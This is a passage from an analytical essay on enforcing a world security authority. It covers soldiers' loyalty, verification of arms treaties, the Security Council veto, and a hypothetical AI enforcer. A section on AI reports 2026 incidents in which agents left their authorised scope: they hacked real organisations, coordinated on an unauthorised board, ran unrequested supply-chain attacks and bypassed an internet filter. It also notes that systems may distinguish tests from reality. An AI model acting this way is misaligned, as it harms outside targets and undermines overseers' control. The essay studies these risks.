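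The few international forces that have served in the field offer little evidence about whether soldiers would obey. In 1934 the League of Nations sent about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers to supervise a plebiscite in the Saar, a territory on the Franco-German border. The contingents got on well and never used their weapons. The United Nations force in Egypt after 1956 patrolled a border, and one enthusiast concluded from it that a world force could prevail by the authority of its arm bands rather than by its weapons. Marshall thought this was far too much to infer from one case. Neither force ordered its soldiers to fight their own country.

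### The Clark-Sohn quotas

Clark and Sohn wanted to recruit soldiers from so many countries that no single national loyalty would matter. They proposed a standing force of 200,000 to 300,000 individual volunteers and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. No country could supply more than 3 per cent of the force, of any of its branches or of its officers.

At those sizes, any one country could have at most 6,000 to 9,000 soldiers in the standing force and 18,000 to 36,000 in the reserve. Recruiters would need soldiers from at least 34 countries, since 33 countries at the 3 per cent cap would make up only 99 per cent of either force. The UN had never assembled a force from that many countries. Its largest peacekeeping force, in the Congo, had more than 20,000 troops from 28 countries at its peak, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *United Nations Peacekeeping* (1965). The standing force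 would have been ten to fifteen times as large as the Congo force.

The 3 per cent cap on each nationality works well when the target is a single country. If a force of 300,000 acted against Brazil and every Brazilian in it refused, the force would lose up to 9,000 soldiers, and no branch would lose more than 3 per cent of its people. The cap works much less well against an alliance. NATO had fifteen members in the early 1960s, so their citizens could have filled up to 45 per cent of the force. A quota based on citizenship also doesn't account for soldiers' sympathies with countries that share their language, religion or politics.

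Clark and Sohn were stricter about command. Five professional officers from smaller countries would lead the force under civilian control, and the plan barred nationals of the twelve most populous states from the top command. Those states were the two superpowers, the four largest countries of western Europe, and China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. The stricter rule makes sense, because one disloyal general can misdirect thousands of obedient soldiers. Sohn also worried that troops might become devoted to a commander. In 1963 he suggested that a committee of five or seven should command the force, with a majority from countries outside the two blocs. Marshall answered that Sohn had no evidence that a committee could command an army, or that officers from uncommitted countries would be impartial.

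The force also could not have bases in the twelve states. Clark and Sohn wanted its main bases on easily defended islands and peninsulas, and Sohn later named Trinidad, Madeira, Iceland, Malta, Cyprus, Zanzibar and Ceylon. Cyprus turned out to be a poor site, because within two years the UN had a force there to restore order, 6,300 strong by the U.S. Naval Institute's count.

Marshall's main objection was that the quotas would rearrange military power wholesale. Countries with large populations and resources would become militarily insignificant by decree, and insignificant countries would become important. He complained that Clark and Sohn offered no evidence that this could be done. The objection is a little unfair, because general disarmament would have stripped the large states of their military power with or without a quota. But he had a point, because the twelve states contained roughly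 two thirds of the world's people yet could supply at most 36 per cent of the soldiers and none of the top commanders. They were also the states whose signatures the plan most needed, so a rule meant to make the force reliable would have made the authority harder to establish.

Marshall also wondered why a force that was supposed to be stronger than any state should need easily defended islands. He thought it more practical to station the force inside the larger industrial countries, as the economist Thomas Schelling had suggested. There it would be close to the factories and ports it relied on, but also within reach of the governments most able to seize it.

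The quota idea still has supporters. Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose a standing force of 600,000 to 1.2 million, with no more than 5 per cent (30,000 to 60,000 soldiers) from any one country. No unit of more than a hundred could consist of a single nationality. Members would declare loyalty to the UN and could take no instructions from governments. After two full enlistments, a total of eight to sixteen years, they could choose which country to live in and acquire its nationality. This would give the pilot another country to live in, but it would not solve the problem of his parents.

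### What changes when the enforcer is an AI system

An AI enforcer has no family near its targets, does not fear death, and does not need a country to retire to or worry about being called a traitor at home. It would not desert in the ordinary sense, or mutiny over pay, casualties or an order to fight its countrymen. This removes this part of the cause during operation, as long as the enforcer acts through machines. Under Turchin's proposal, people would still have to act on the AI Police's reports and could refuse, so the cause would remain. A builder could also give an AI system a secret loyalty to one country, but would have to do so deliberately, whereas most soldiers are already patriotic when they join.

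An AI force also loses the protection of the quota, which worked because soldiers from 34 or more countries would rarely all have the same reason to refuse the same order. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they tend to share the same faults. If a flaw leads one copy to misread an order, many others probably will too.

The nearest equivalent of the cap would be an enforcer combining models that different countries built separately, like Neyman's paired American and Chinese watchmen. But only a few countries can build the most capable models, and if two of them built the enforcer, each would supply half of it rather than 3 per cent. Their models might also fail in similar ways, because developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text.

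### Territory, power, chips and repair

Some readers of Marshall's draft suggested a compromise: states would keep control of their arms factories and other facilities but could use them only as agents of the world authority. Marshall did not think this would work. He argued that if the authority's force is to be beyond challenge by any state, states must also be unable to cripple it by withholding what it needs.

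France and the Soviet Union had just refused to pay their shares of the Congo operation, which Bloomfield wrote brought the UN to the verge of bankruptcy. Withholding electricity from an AI enforcer would work faster than withholding pay from soldiers. A garrison that loses its supply line can live on its stores for weeks, but a data centre that loses its electricity stops once its batteries and generator fuel run out. The enforcer would also need replacement chips, which come from a handful of factories, with the most advanced ones concentrated in Taiwan. Technicians would need access to the machines to repair them, and the government that controls the territory decides who gets in.

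These needs make the old argument about where to put bases harder to settle. Malta or Zanzibar could house a battalion, but a small island would struggle to power a large data centre. An AI enforcer would more likely run in the large industrial countries, where Schelling wanted to put the Peace Force. Each host could cut the power or send troops into the data centre.

Software has an advantage over a battalion because operators can run a copy of it elsewhere. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would divide the world into 11 to 20 regions and keep between 5 and 10 per cent of their force's arms in each, so that no region could gain much by seizing them. The same rule for computers would limit the loss from any one region to a tenth of the total. Chip factories would be much harder to spread out. The enforcer would therefore depend on power station workers, chip makers and repair crews instead of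 soldiers. That dependence would end only if machines took over their work as well, but people would then lose a protection against tyranny, because they could no longer stop the enforcer by refusing to work.

### Keeping to the authorised scope

If an AI enforcer has no country to be loyal to, its reliability depends on whether it keeps to its authorised scope, meaning the targets, tools and actions its operators have permitted. Both halves of Morgenthau's definition still apply, since a system might ignore its instructions or pursue the assigned task with a different idea of what the task allows. The likely harm differs, because a soldier who refuses an order may let an aggressor go unpunished, while a system that leaves its scope may attack someone nobody told it to attack.

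In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and happened during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If a world authority took that long to learn that its enforcer had attacked a member state, the member might already have retaliated against the wrong country.

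*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them (58 per cent) joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

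So something like a mutiny can happen without the motives behind human mutinies. Hundreds of agents acted together outside their instructions, though they had no homeland or grievance. The other 500 did not join, so copies of similar systems do not always fail together. This is only somewhat reassuring, because 700 attackers were enough.

The problem affected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so the people who set the boundaries were partly at fault. Whoever writes a specification for a world enforcer could make the same kind of mistake.

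The UK government's AI Security Institute has produced the most useful numbers, because it ran its tests repeatedly and entirely in simulation. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against dangerous hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software the victim trusts. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026).

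The institute counted completed attacks, so the newer model's higher rate may reflect greater skill at completing them rather than a greater inclination to leave its scope. The distinction hardly matters to a potential victim. If runs are independent, a system that completes such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs has about a 48 per cent chance of completing at least one over ten runs. At 29.2 per cent, the chance is about 97 per cent.

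Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The report is second-hand and gives no failure rate, but OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, which makes the finding easier to believe.

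In a smaller incident on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot a question (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models.

### From present agents to a future enforcer

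These cases are limited evidence of how an AI enforcer would behave. The companies and the institute were testing how well the models could hack, sometimes with safeguards off, and a model is more likely to attack something in such a test than during routine office work. None of the models was designed to police a treaty. Neyman assumes that researchers will have largely solved alignment before anyone builds a night watchman, so failures in 2026 do not refute his proposal, though they do show that his assumption does not hold yet.

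On the other hand, an enforcer's daily work would be much more like these tests than like sorting invoices. It would have to break into computers, disable weapons and act before a government could hide the evidence. Because it would do this continuously, its failure rate would have to be extremely low. An enforcer that made 1,000 decisions a day and overstepped its scope in one out of 10,000 would do so about every ten days.

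An AI enforcer is clearly easier to test than human troops. Nobody could have rehearsed an order to bomb Moscow with real Russian soldiers to learn what share of them would obey. Evaluators can put an AI system through thousands of simulated crises and count its failures, as the UK institute did on a small scale. Governments could agree on a maximum failure rate before they installed the system. But these results are reliable only if the system behaves the same way in a real crisis, and a very capable system may be able to tell a real crisis from a simulated one.

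In operation, an AI enforcer would replace the problem of soldiers' divided loyalties with the problem of keeping the machine within its scope, and judging by the evidence from 2026, no existing system could be relied on to stay there. A government would have good reason to refuse to sign a treaty that relied on such a system, so the problem would also obstruct founding. OpenAI was able to stop its training run in September because it still controlled the computers, so that case offers little reassurance. Shutting down Neyman's night watchman would require the major powers' consent, and if it exceeded its scope in favour of one of them, that power might well refuse.

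## Detecting violations by states

Even an enforcer that always obeyed its instructions could act only against the violations it found. During the Cold War, human inspectors would have had to find them, and governments argued for years about how many inspectors there should be, what they could look at and whether they were spies. These arguments mixed the problem that inspectors might miss a hidden weapon with the problem that a government might refuse to let them in. AI could help a great deal with finding hidden weapons, but much less with a government's refusal to allow inspections.

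### Why inspection alone could not police atomic energy

American officials had stopped believing that inspection alone would be a sufficient safeguard before Baruch made his speech. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) examined the most popular proposal of the day, under which states would keep their own atomic industries, promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. After seven weeks of work, including visits to the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, the five consultants unanimously concluded that the proposal offered no prospect of security.

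Their first reason was that peaceful and military atomic work are largely the same until a late stage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspectors would have to control every step from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. One diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium by forcing gas through fine barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the plant's operators, check instruments and accounts, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

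The consultants thought the human difficulties were worse. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers checking other people's work for signs of bad faith, and the report called their likely motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Foreigners with legal immunity would ask questions in mines and factories and learn industrial secrets, which Americans would probably hate as much as anyone. Officials would sometimes threaten or bribe inspectors, or be accused of it. Each state would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

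The consultants still regarded inspection as vital, but wanted inspectors to have less to do. They thought national rivalry made the policing impossible, so they proposed the international ownership that Baruch adopted. In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*, the physicist Bernard Feld called this a classic case of a perfect technical solution that ignored politics. The plan would have put outsiders in charge of important parts of national economies. Feld's criticism is fair, but he also doubted that the Soviet government of the late 1940s would have seriously considered any control plan.

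### Why deeper cuts leave less room for error

By the mid-1950s both sides had bombs, and inspectors would have had to account for weapons made years earlier. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who advised President Eisenhower, reported in the same issue of Daedalus that physical methods alone would leave past production uncertain by 50 to 500 large weapons, though he hoped further study would narrow the range. In 1955 the Western governments had withdrawn their own proposal to abolish nuclear weapons because some American experts feared that nobody could solve this problem. Wiesner thought the withdrawal was a tragedy, because the Soviet proposal of that May had much in common with the Western one.

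Hidden weapons matter more when the treaty allows fewer of them. Suppose a state hides 100 bombs. If each side may keep 1,000, the cheating state has 10 per cent more than its rival. If each may keep 100, it has twice as many, and if neither may keep any, it is the only nuclear power.

Wiesner gave an example of a treaty that could tolerate large errors, in which each side keeps 200 missiles in concrete shelters. He calculated that an attacker would need 1,000 missiles, accurate enough for half to land within a mile of their targets, to have a 90 per cent chance of leaving the other side with ten or fewer. A cheat would therefore have to build about 800 missiles in secret, which even modest inspection should detect. He warned that such calculations depend heavily on the assumed accuracy of the missiles, but the margin for error is wide, whereas a total ban has no such margin.

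Small violations are also harder to find. Inspectors need to discover only one hidden missile to prove a breach. If each hidden missile has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, a state that hides 50 has a 92 per cent chance of being caught, while one that hides five has a 23 per cent chance. A total ban is therefore harder to verify than a treaty that permits hundreds of missiles, because inspectors must catch small violations as well as large ones.

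This is a serious problem for a security-only authority, which is supposed to eventually hold a monopoly of force. Wiesner proposed letting both sides keep a small nuclear force until they had confidence in the inspectors. But the great powers could then defy the authority throughout its early years, when its own force would be new and untested.

### Inspectors as spies

Because small hidden stocks mattered, the United States wanted to count the arms that states kept as well as those they destroyed. The United States and the Soviet Union had already disagreed about this in September 1961, seven months before the American disarmament outline. The Soviet negotiator Valerian Zorin said that control beyond the disarmament measures themselves became "the collection of intelligence", according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961).

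The joint statement of principles that month was possible only because the Americans dropped a sentence on the subject. McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, advised Washington to leave the sentence out and restate the American position in a separate letter. They feared that if the United States rejected a text over one sentence, it would seem to be looking for a pretext to avoid agreement. So the two governments began the disarmament talks without having settled what inspectors could count.

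The Soviet fear of espionage had a sound military basis. The United States kept bombers at bases around the Soviet Union, and Soviet commanders protected their forces partly by keeping their locations secret. An inspector who counted missiles could also report their positions. A history from the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, describes an impasse from 1946 to 1970. The United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union usually replied that any inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

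Louis Sohn, the co-author of the Clark-Sohn plan, suggested a way round this, which Wiesner adopted. At each stage of disarmament, the inspectors would choose part of a country without warning and search it thoroughly. The area open to them would grow as the country disarmed. The government would not know where it could safely hide weapons, and in the early stages it would keep most of its territory secret. The scheme depends on stopping the government from moving weapons out of an area once the inspectors have chosen it, which would be difficult if the weapon were a missile on a lorry.

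### The argument over test-ban inspections

In the negotiations on banning nuclear tests, many of these questions became a dispute about the number of monitoring stations. An underground explosion sends out waves that resemble those of a small earthquake, and in 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to tell the two apart. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that two American physicists wanted about 650 stations, enough to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The experts settled on a British design with 160 to 170 posts on land, which would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

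The remaining tenth would be ambiguous. Soviet experts estimated that there would be 20 of these events a year, and American experts estimated 100. The Western delegations wanted inspectors to visit every site, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case and every member to have a veto. The Americans then concluded from new tests in Nevada that earthquakes of a given size might be ten to fifteen times as common as the experts had assumed.

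TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* lists the later offers. In August 1960 the United States wanted 20 on-site inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three. The Americans had already told the Soviet side in January that two or three would not be acceptable, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko's objection that the United States was still tying the number of inspections to the number of unidentified events.

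The Americans had a good technical reason to do so. Suppose one of 100 ambiguous events is a secret test and inspectors choose their sites at random. With seven visits they have a 7 per cent chance of finding it, and with three visits a 3 per cent chance. But a state that wants a new weapon usually has to test more than once. If ten of the 100 events are secret tests, seven visits have a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one, and three visits have a 27 per cent chance. Seven visits might therefore have deterred a state from running a series of tests, though not from running just one.

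Both sides had stopped testing while the diplomats argued. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification among the things that hampered the talks, along with domestic pressure to resume tests and the wish to win over public opinion. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Better inspection would not have saved the moratorium, because the Soviet Union resumed testing openly.

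### What AI could add

In 1966 the engineer D. F. Parkhill imagined a computer network that could police an arms-control agreement. The American armed forces were linking their command and intelligence computers, and he thought the Soviet Union might be doing the same. He thought the two networks might one day form "a global peace-control system under the United Nations", which could also help run peacekeeping operations. People would presumably still have had to interpret much of what such a network collected, but AI could now do a large part of that work.

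Auditing is dreary work for people, but an AI system could compare the accounts, electricity use, deliveries and satellite images of thousands of plants every hour. It could also combine signs that mean little separately. For example, a factory might look ordinary from above but use far too much power for its declared output. Feld suggested in 1960 that inspectors keep a census of specialists and look for scientists who vanish from ordinary work, though he worried about students who went straight from university into secret laboratories. AI would make such a census cheap to run, but people who fear surveillance would consider that a drawback.

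Constant monitoring would also give earlier warning of a breakout. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* required that danger signals come early enough for other nations to act. Baruch thought a state could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, so an annual inspection might come too late.

But an AI system can analyse only what sensors and records give it. A finished warhead in a cellar gives off very little that sensors can detect from a distance. Better analysis of old production records might narrow Wiesner's range of 50 to 500 weapons, but it could not restore falsified or burned records. Biological weapons are even harder to detect. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann observe in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that satellites can help reveal nuclear weapons work, while a dangerous biological laboratory may be small and employ few people. They point to the illegal drug trade as a large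 secret business that survives existing government surveillance.

A cheating state would also have AI systems, and could use them to invent consistent false accounts or design decoys. Some tricks need no AI. The Western experts at Geneva noted that, at most seismic stations, switching a few wires would make the first wave from an explosion look like one from an earthquake. An AI system given the false signal would make the same mistake as a human seismologist. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed the test ban, compared evading it to bootlegging, and said the bootlegger has "a great advantage" over the police.

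AI might help most with the objection that inspection is a form of spying. Peterson and colleagues favour a decentralised network of automatic monitors that shows humans nothing unless it detects something all parties have agreed in advance to treat as an alarm. A monitor in a missile factory, for example, could count the missiles and report each day only that the total was within the limit. Foreign governments would not learn how the missiles worked or where they went, so the host country would have less reason to call it spying.

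Such a monitor would be hard to build. The host must be sure that the monitor has no hidden channel for sending out secrets, and everyone else must be sure that the host is not feeding it false pictures. Peterson and colleagues think computers would have to become much more secure first. If the monitor raised an alarm, governments would want to see the evidence before they risked a war over it, but the evidence might consist of the secrets the monitor was meant to protect.

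The US National Security Agency once tried something similar on a smaller scale. William Binney, a senior official, started a surveillance system called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the 11 September 2001 attacks, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. A government that agrees to a limited monitor has to consider that someone may later remove the limits.

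### Why most alarms would be false

Violations are rare, so even an accurate monitoring system would mostly accuse the innocent. Suppose an AI system watches 10,000 lawful sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given year. It would make an average of 10 false accusations a year. If there is also one real violation each year, and the system has a 95 per cent chance of catching it, it would make an average of 0.95 true accusations a year. Only about 9 per cent of its accusations would be true.

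Lower false-alarm rates would help a great deal:

| False-alarm rate per site per year | False accusations per year | True accusations per year | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 0.95 | 9 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 | 0.95 | 49 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | 0.1 | 0.95 | 90 per cent |

Catching every real breach instead of 95 per cent of them would hardly change the first row, because the 10 false accusations would remain. If states broke the rules less often, each accusation would be less likely to be true. With only one real breach in ten years, the share of true accusations in the first row would fall below 1 per cent.

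Inspectors could visit every suspicious site, but that would take about 11 visits a year, and the old argument about how many visits to allow would start again. If only one of 11 alarms were a real breach and the treaty allowed three visits, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 27 per cent chance of visiting the right one. With seven visits, the chance would be 64 per cent. AI would still be a great improvement on sending inspectors to 10,000 sites, but inspectors would still need to visit some.

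The lowest error rates would also be hard to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001 per cent, evaluators would need about 300,000 site-years without a false alarm, or 30 years of watching 10,000 sites. Simulations could shorten this, but only if they included the unusual events that happen at real factories. The 95 per cent detection rate is even harder to check, because nobody knows how many breaches the system missed. If one model processes the data from every site, a bad update could also cause false alarms at hundreds of factories at once.

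### Checking limits on AI training

Neyman's night watchman and his fallback of a conventional treaty both depend on detecting forbidden AI training.

The largest training runs are fairly easy to locate. They need many thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a town and a lot of cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph the buildings. Since few factories make the most advanced chips, inspectors could also count the chips as they leave and try to account for them later. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. The same data centre can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions, just as the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

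Inspectors could check declared work by sampling it. The operator would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. An inspector would choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation and see whether the results matched. If the operator had falsified 1 per cent of the intervals, checking 300 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified interval. But this method would not detect undeclared chips. It also exposes the model and its data to the inspector, so states would probably want an automatic monitor to do the checking, which would raise the difficulties already described.

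A trained model is also much easier to hide than uranium. It is a file, and a spy could copy it onto a few disks and leave the original in place. As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, so a treaty would have to cover smaller data centres, of which there are many more. At the same error rate, ten times as many lawful sites would produce ten times as many false alarms.

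An international body might be able to detect violations if it owned every data centre above a certain size, as the Baruch Plan proposed for dangerous nuclear facilities in 1946. Governments that now regard such data centres as a source of national power would probably object, much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

### When better detection is not enough

The test ban helps separate technical doubt from political refusal, because the technical problem later became much smaller. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. One of the main reasons was doubt that seismologists could monitor underground tests. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network planned at Geneva. Governments still did not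 ban underground tests, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 in the three decades after the talks of the early 1960s.

Inadequate detection had been a real obstacle, but it had also let governments avoid deciding whether they wanted to stop. Richards and Zavales argue that experts can measure what a monitoring system detects, but whether it detects enough is ultimately a political question. Wiesner knew Western experts who were so afraid of Soviet deceit that no imaginable inspection system would have reassured them.

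In 1957, however, the Soviet Union agreed to allow control posts on its own territory, and it later offered a few on-site inspections. Satellites then let states make some checks without permission. The phrase "existing means of detection", used in the 1961 test-ban talks, developed into "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's use of its own instruments to check compliance with a treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles and relied on these means to count silos and submarines.

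AI could probably help most with detecting violations. It could extract more information from satellites and distant sensors, so states could check more agreements without requesting on-site inspections. For weapons large enough to see from outside, this would remove part of the obstacle to founding an authority. But the final steps to total disarmament depend on finding small weapons inside buildings, and a person or machine would still have to go inside to look for them.

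Better remote detection could even make some governments less willing to agree. Missile submarines and mobile launchers survive a first strike because the enemy does not know where they are. An AI system that could find all of them would be excellent for monitoring a treaty, but it would be just as useful for planning an attack. A nuclear power that depends on hiding its forces would then have more reason than Zorin had to call monitoring espionage.

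Once an enforcer was operating, AI would remove this cause of failure to the extent that it came from tired or scarce inspectors. Errors would instead come from false alarms and tampered sensors, and weapons that no sensor can detect would remain a problem. When the enforcer was being founded, AI would help governments that would disarm if they could check on their rivals. It would not change the mind of a government that, like Sobolev's in 1946, refused all outside control.

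## The great powers' veto and the arms behind it

Finding a violation achieves nothing unless someone then decides to act and is strong enough to do it. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council makes that decision, and any of five governments can block it by voting no, which is the legal veto. A state with nuclear weapons can also exercise a physical veto by making enforcement so dangerous that nobody attempts it, whatever the voting rule. The five governments with the legal veto all have nuclear weapons today, so the two vetoes are easy to confuse, but an AI enforcer would affect them very differently.

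### How the Security Council votes

Article 5 of the League of Nations Covenant required the agreement of every member represented at a meeting for most decisions, which gave each of them a veto (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020, *A History of Global Governance*). The founders of the United Nations limited the veto to five members.

The United Nations' *The Security Council*, a yearbook chapter on 1946 and 1947, sets out the original rules. The Council had eleven members. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States held permanent seats, and the General Assembly elected the other six, normally for two years. Procedural decisions needed the votes of any seven members. All other decisions needed seven votes that included those of all five permanent members. The Council has had fifteen members since 1965 and now needs nine votes, but the permanent members have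 kept their veto.

The Charter limits the veto by requiring a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or military force. If a permanent member invades its neighbour, it must abstain from a vote on recommending mediation, but it can veto any order to drive its army back.

The permanent members can also block any attempt to remove the veto, because amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones. In *The United Nations Security Council Veto in the New World Order*, Keith Sellen (1992), a US Army lawyer, proposed that his government lead a reform to adopt a double majority, under which a decision would need two separate majorities but no single state could block it. He reasoned that American security would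 improve as international security did. That may be true in the long run, but a government that gives up its veto loses the protection at once and gains only if the Council then behaves well.

### The force that Article 43 promised

Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters only, and his plan included no troops. Under Article 43 of the Charter, however, all members promised to provide the Council with armed forces, assistance and rights of passage when it called for them. Each member, or group of members, was to negotiate a special agreement with the Council on the number, type, readiness and location of its forces, but no government has ever signed one.

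In February 1946 the Council gave the job of working out the principles to the Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives. A year later the Council set a deadline of 30 April 1947. The committee met the deadline with a report of 41 articles, which the United Nations' *Article 43* reproduces. All five delegations accepted 25 outright. The Soviet Union accepted two more on a condition, and the committee was split on the remaining 14.

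Even the 25 agreed articles described a much weaker force than Clark and Sohn later wanted. It would consist of national units, and the permanent members would at first supply most of them. Each contingent would keep its own commander and military discipline, and the commander could communicate directly with his government on any matter.

The main disagreements set the Soviet Union against a majority led by the United States and Britain:

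| Question | Majority | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the five permanent members | Comparable overall, but free to differ widely between land, sea and air | Equal in overall strength and in composition |
| Where forces wait between operations | Anywhere the contributing state has a legal right to be | Inside the contributing state's own borders, except in former enemy countries |
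| Help from other members | A general guarantee of passage and of the use of available bases | Assistance and passage under specific agreements, with no mention of bases |
| Withdrawal after an operation | As soon as possible, on dates the Council sets | Within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decides otherwise |

The outcome of the dispute over contributions would have greatly affected the force's strength. Suppose the strongest of the five could spare 1,000 bombers and the weakest only 50. Under the Soviet rule, each would have sent 50, for a total of 250, unless the Council made an exception. The committee had also agreed that nobody should urge a state to build up its forces for the UN's sake, so the weakest member would have had no duty to catch up. Under the majority's rule, the strongest could have sent all 1,000 bombers and few soldiers. The force would have been much more powerful,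 but it would have depended on one country, presumably the United States, for its air power.

The veto was a large part of the dispute over withdrawal, because any permanent member could use it to block agreement and the two sides wanted opposite outcomes when there was no agreement. Under the majority's text, a permanent member that wanted to keep its troops in a foreign country could veto every timetable for withdrawing them. Under the Soviet text, the troops had to leave unless their stay was extended, and any permanent member could veto the extension.

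Some disagreements cut across Cold War lines. China and France wanted the right to take their forces back for self-defence or in a national emergency, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refused. France and Britain wanted the option of separate commanders for land, sea and air under a supreme commander, while the other three were content with an article on overall commanders.

On 25 June 1947 the Council asked the committee for a provisional estimate of the force's size, and received one five days later. But the Council could not agree on the article about contributions, and it never discussed the other articles on which the committee had split. It adjourned the discussion on 15 July 1947 and did not return to it. In 1948 the committee was still discussing the size of the five powers' shares and the location of their forces.

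In November 1950 the General Assembly tried to get round the deadlock with its "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which recommended that every member keep some units trained and ready for UN service if the Council or the Assembly called for them. The recommendation was not binding, and the resolution left each government free to use the same units in its own defence. The Assembly also urged the Council to take up Article 43 again, but the Council did not.

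When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council was able to recommend that members help South Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and wasn't there to use the veto. Even then, the Council had no force of its own. The United States provided the commander and most of the foreign troops, and it would probably have fought without the Council's recommendation.

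### Enforcement against a nuclear power

Suppose a nuclear-armed state has seized a province from its neighbour, and other governments are considering whether to expel it. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it will respond by firing a missile at a city and killing a million people, the expected number of deaths is 50,000, not counting soldiers. Each government has to weigh those deaths against the fate of a province it may hardly care about. The calculation is the same whether the Council needs the consent of five permanent members or a simple majority.

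Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows both the legal veto and the military one. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against it on 25 February 2022, and five days later 141 states condemned the invasion in the General Assembly. Many of them sent Ukraine weapons, but none sent its army to fight Russia. Without the legal veto, the Council could have ordered UN members to expel the Russian army, but it's hard to see who would have obeyed.

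The physical veto has limits. *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) counts roughly eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. In two of them, Britain's war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands and Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, the side without the bomb attacked first. A nuclear threat is evidently not very convincing when the state making it could survive losing. A world authority might therefore be able to push a nuclear power out of someone else's territory, though at considerable risk. But a security-only authority would also have to disarm that power. This would threaten the state's survival, or at least its leaders might think so, and their nuclear threat would be far more believable.

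### What a world force could threaten

The disarmament plans of the early 1960s were supposed to avoid this problem by disarming the great powers while the world force grew. The force would then face countries that no longer had nuclear weapons but still knew how to make them. Thomas Schelling considered this case in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963). He did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy for such a force, because finding one was already hard for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union in the familiar world of rival armies.

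Schelling (2005) had listed some of the difficulties three years earlier in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960. He asked whether a world authority would have the same weaknesses as a national one. Its threats of massive retaliation might not be believable, its forces might be open to surprise attack, and its members might lack the resolve for an awful collective decision when the offence was only "nibbling aggression or bland violation".

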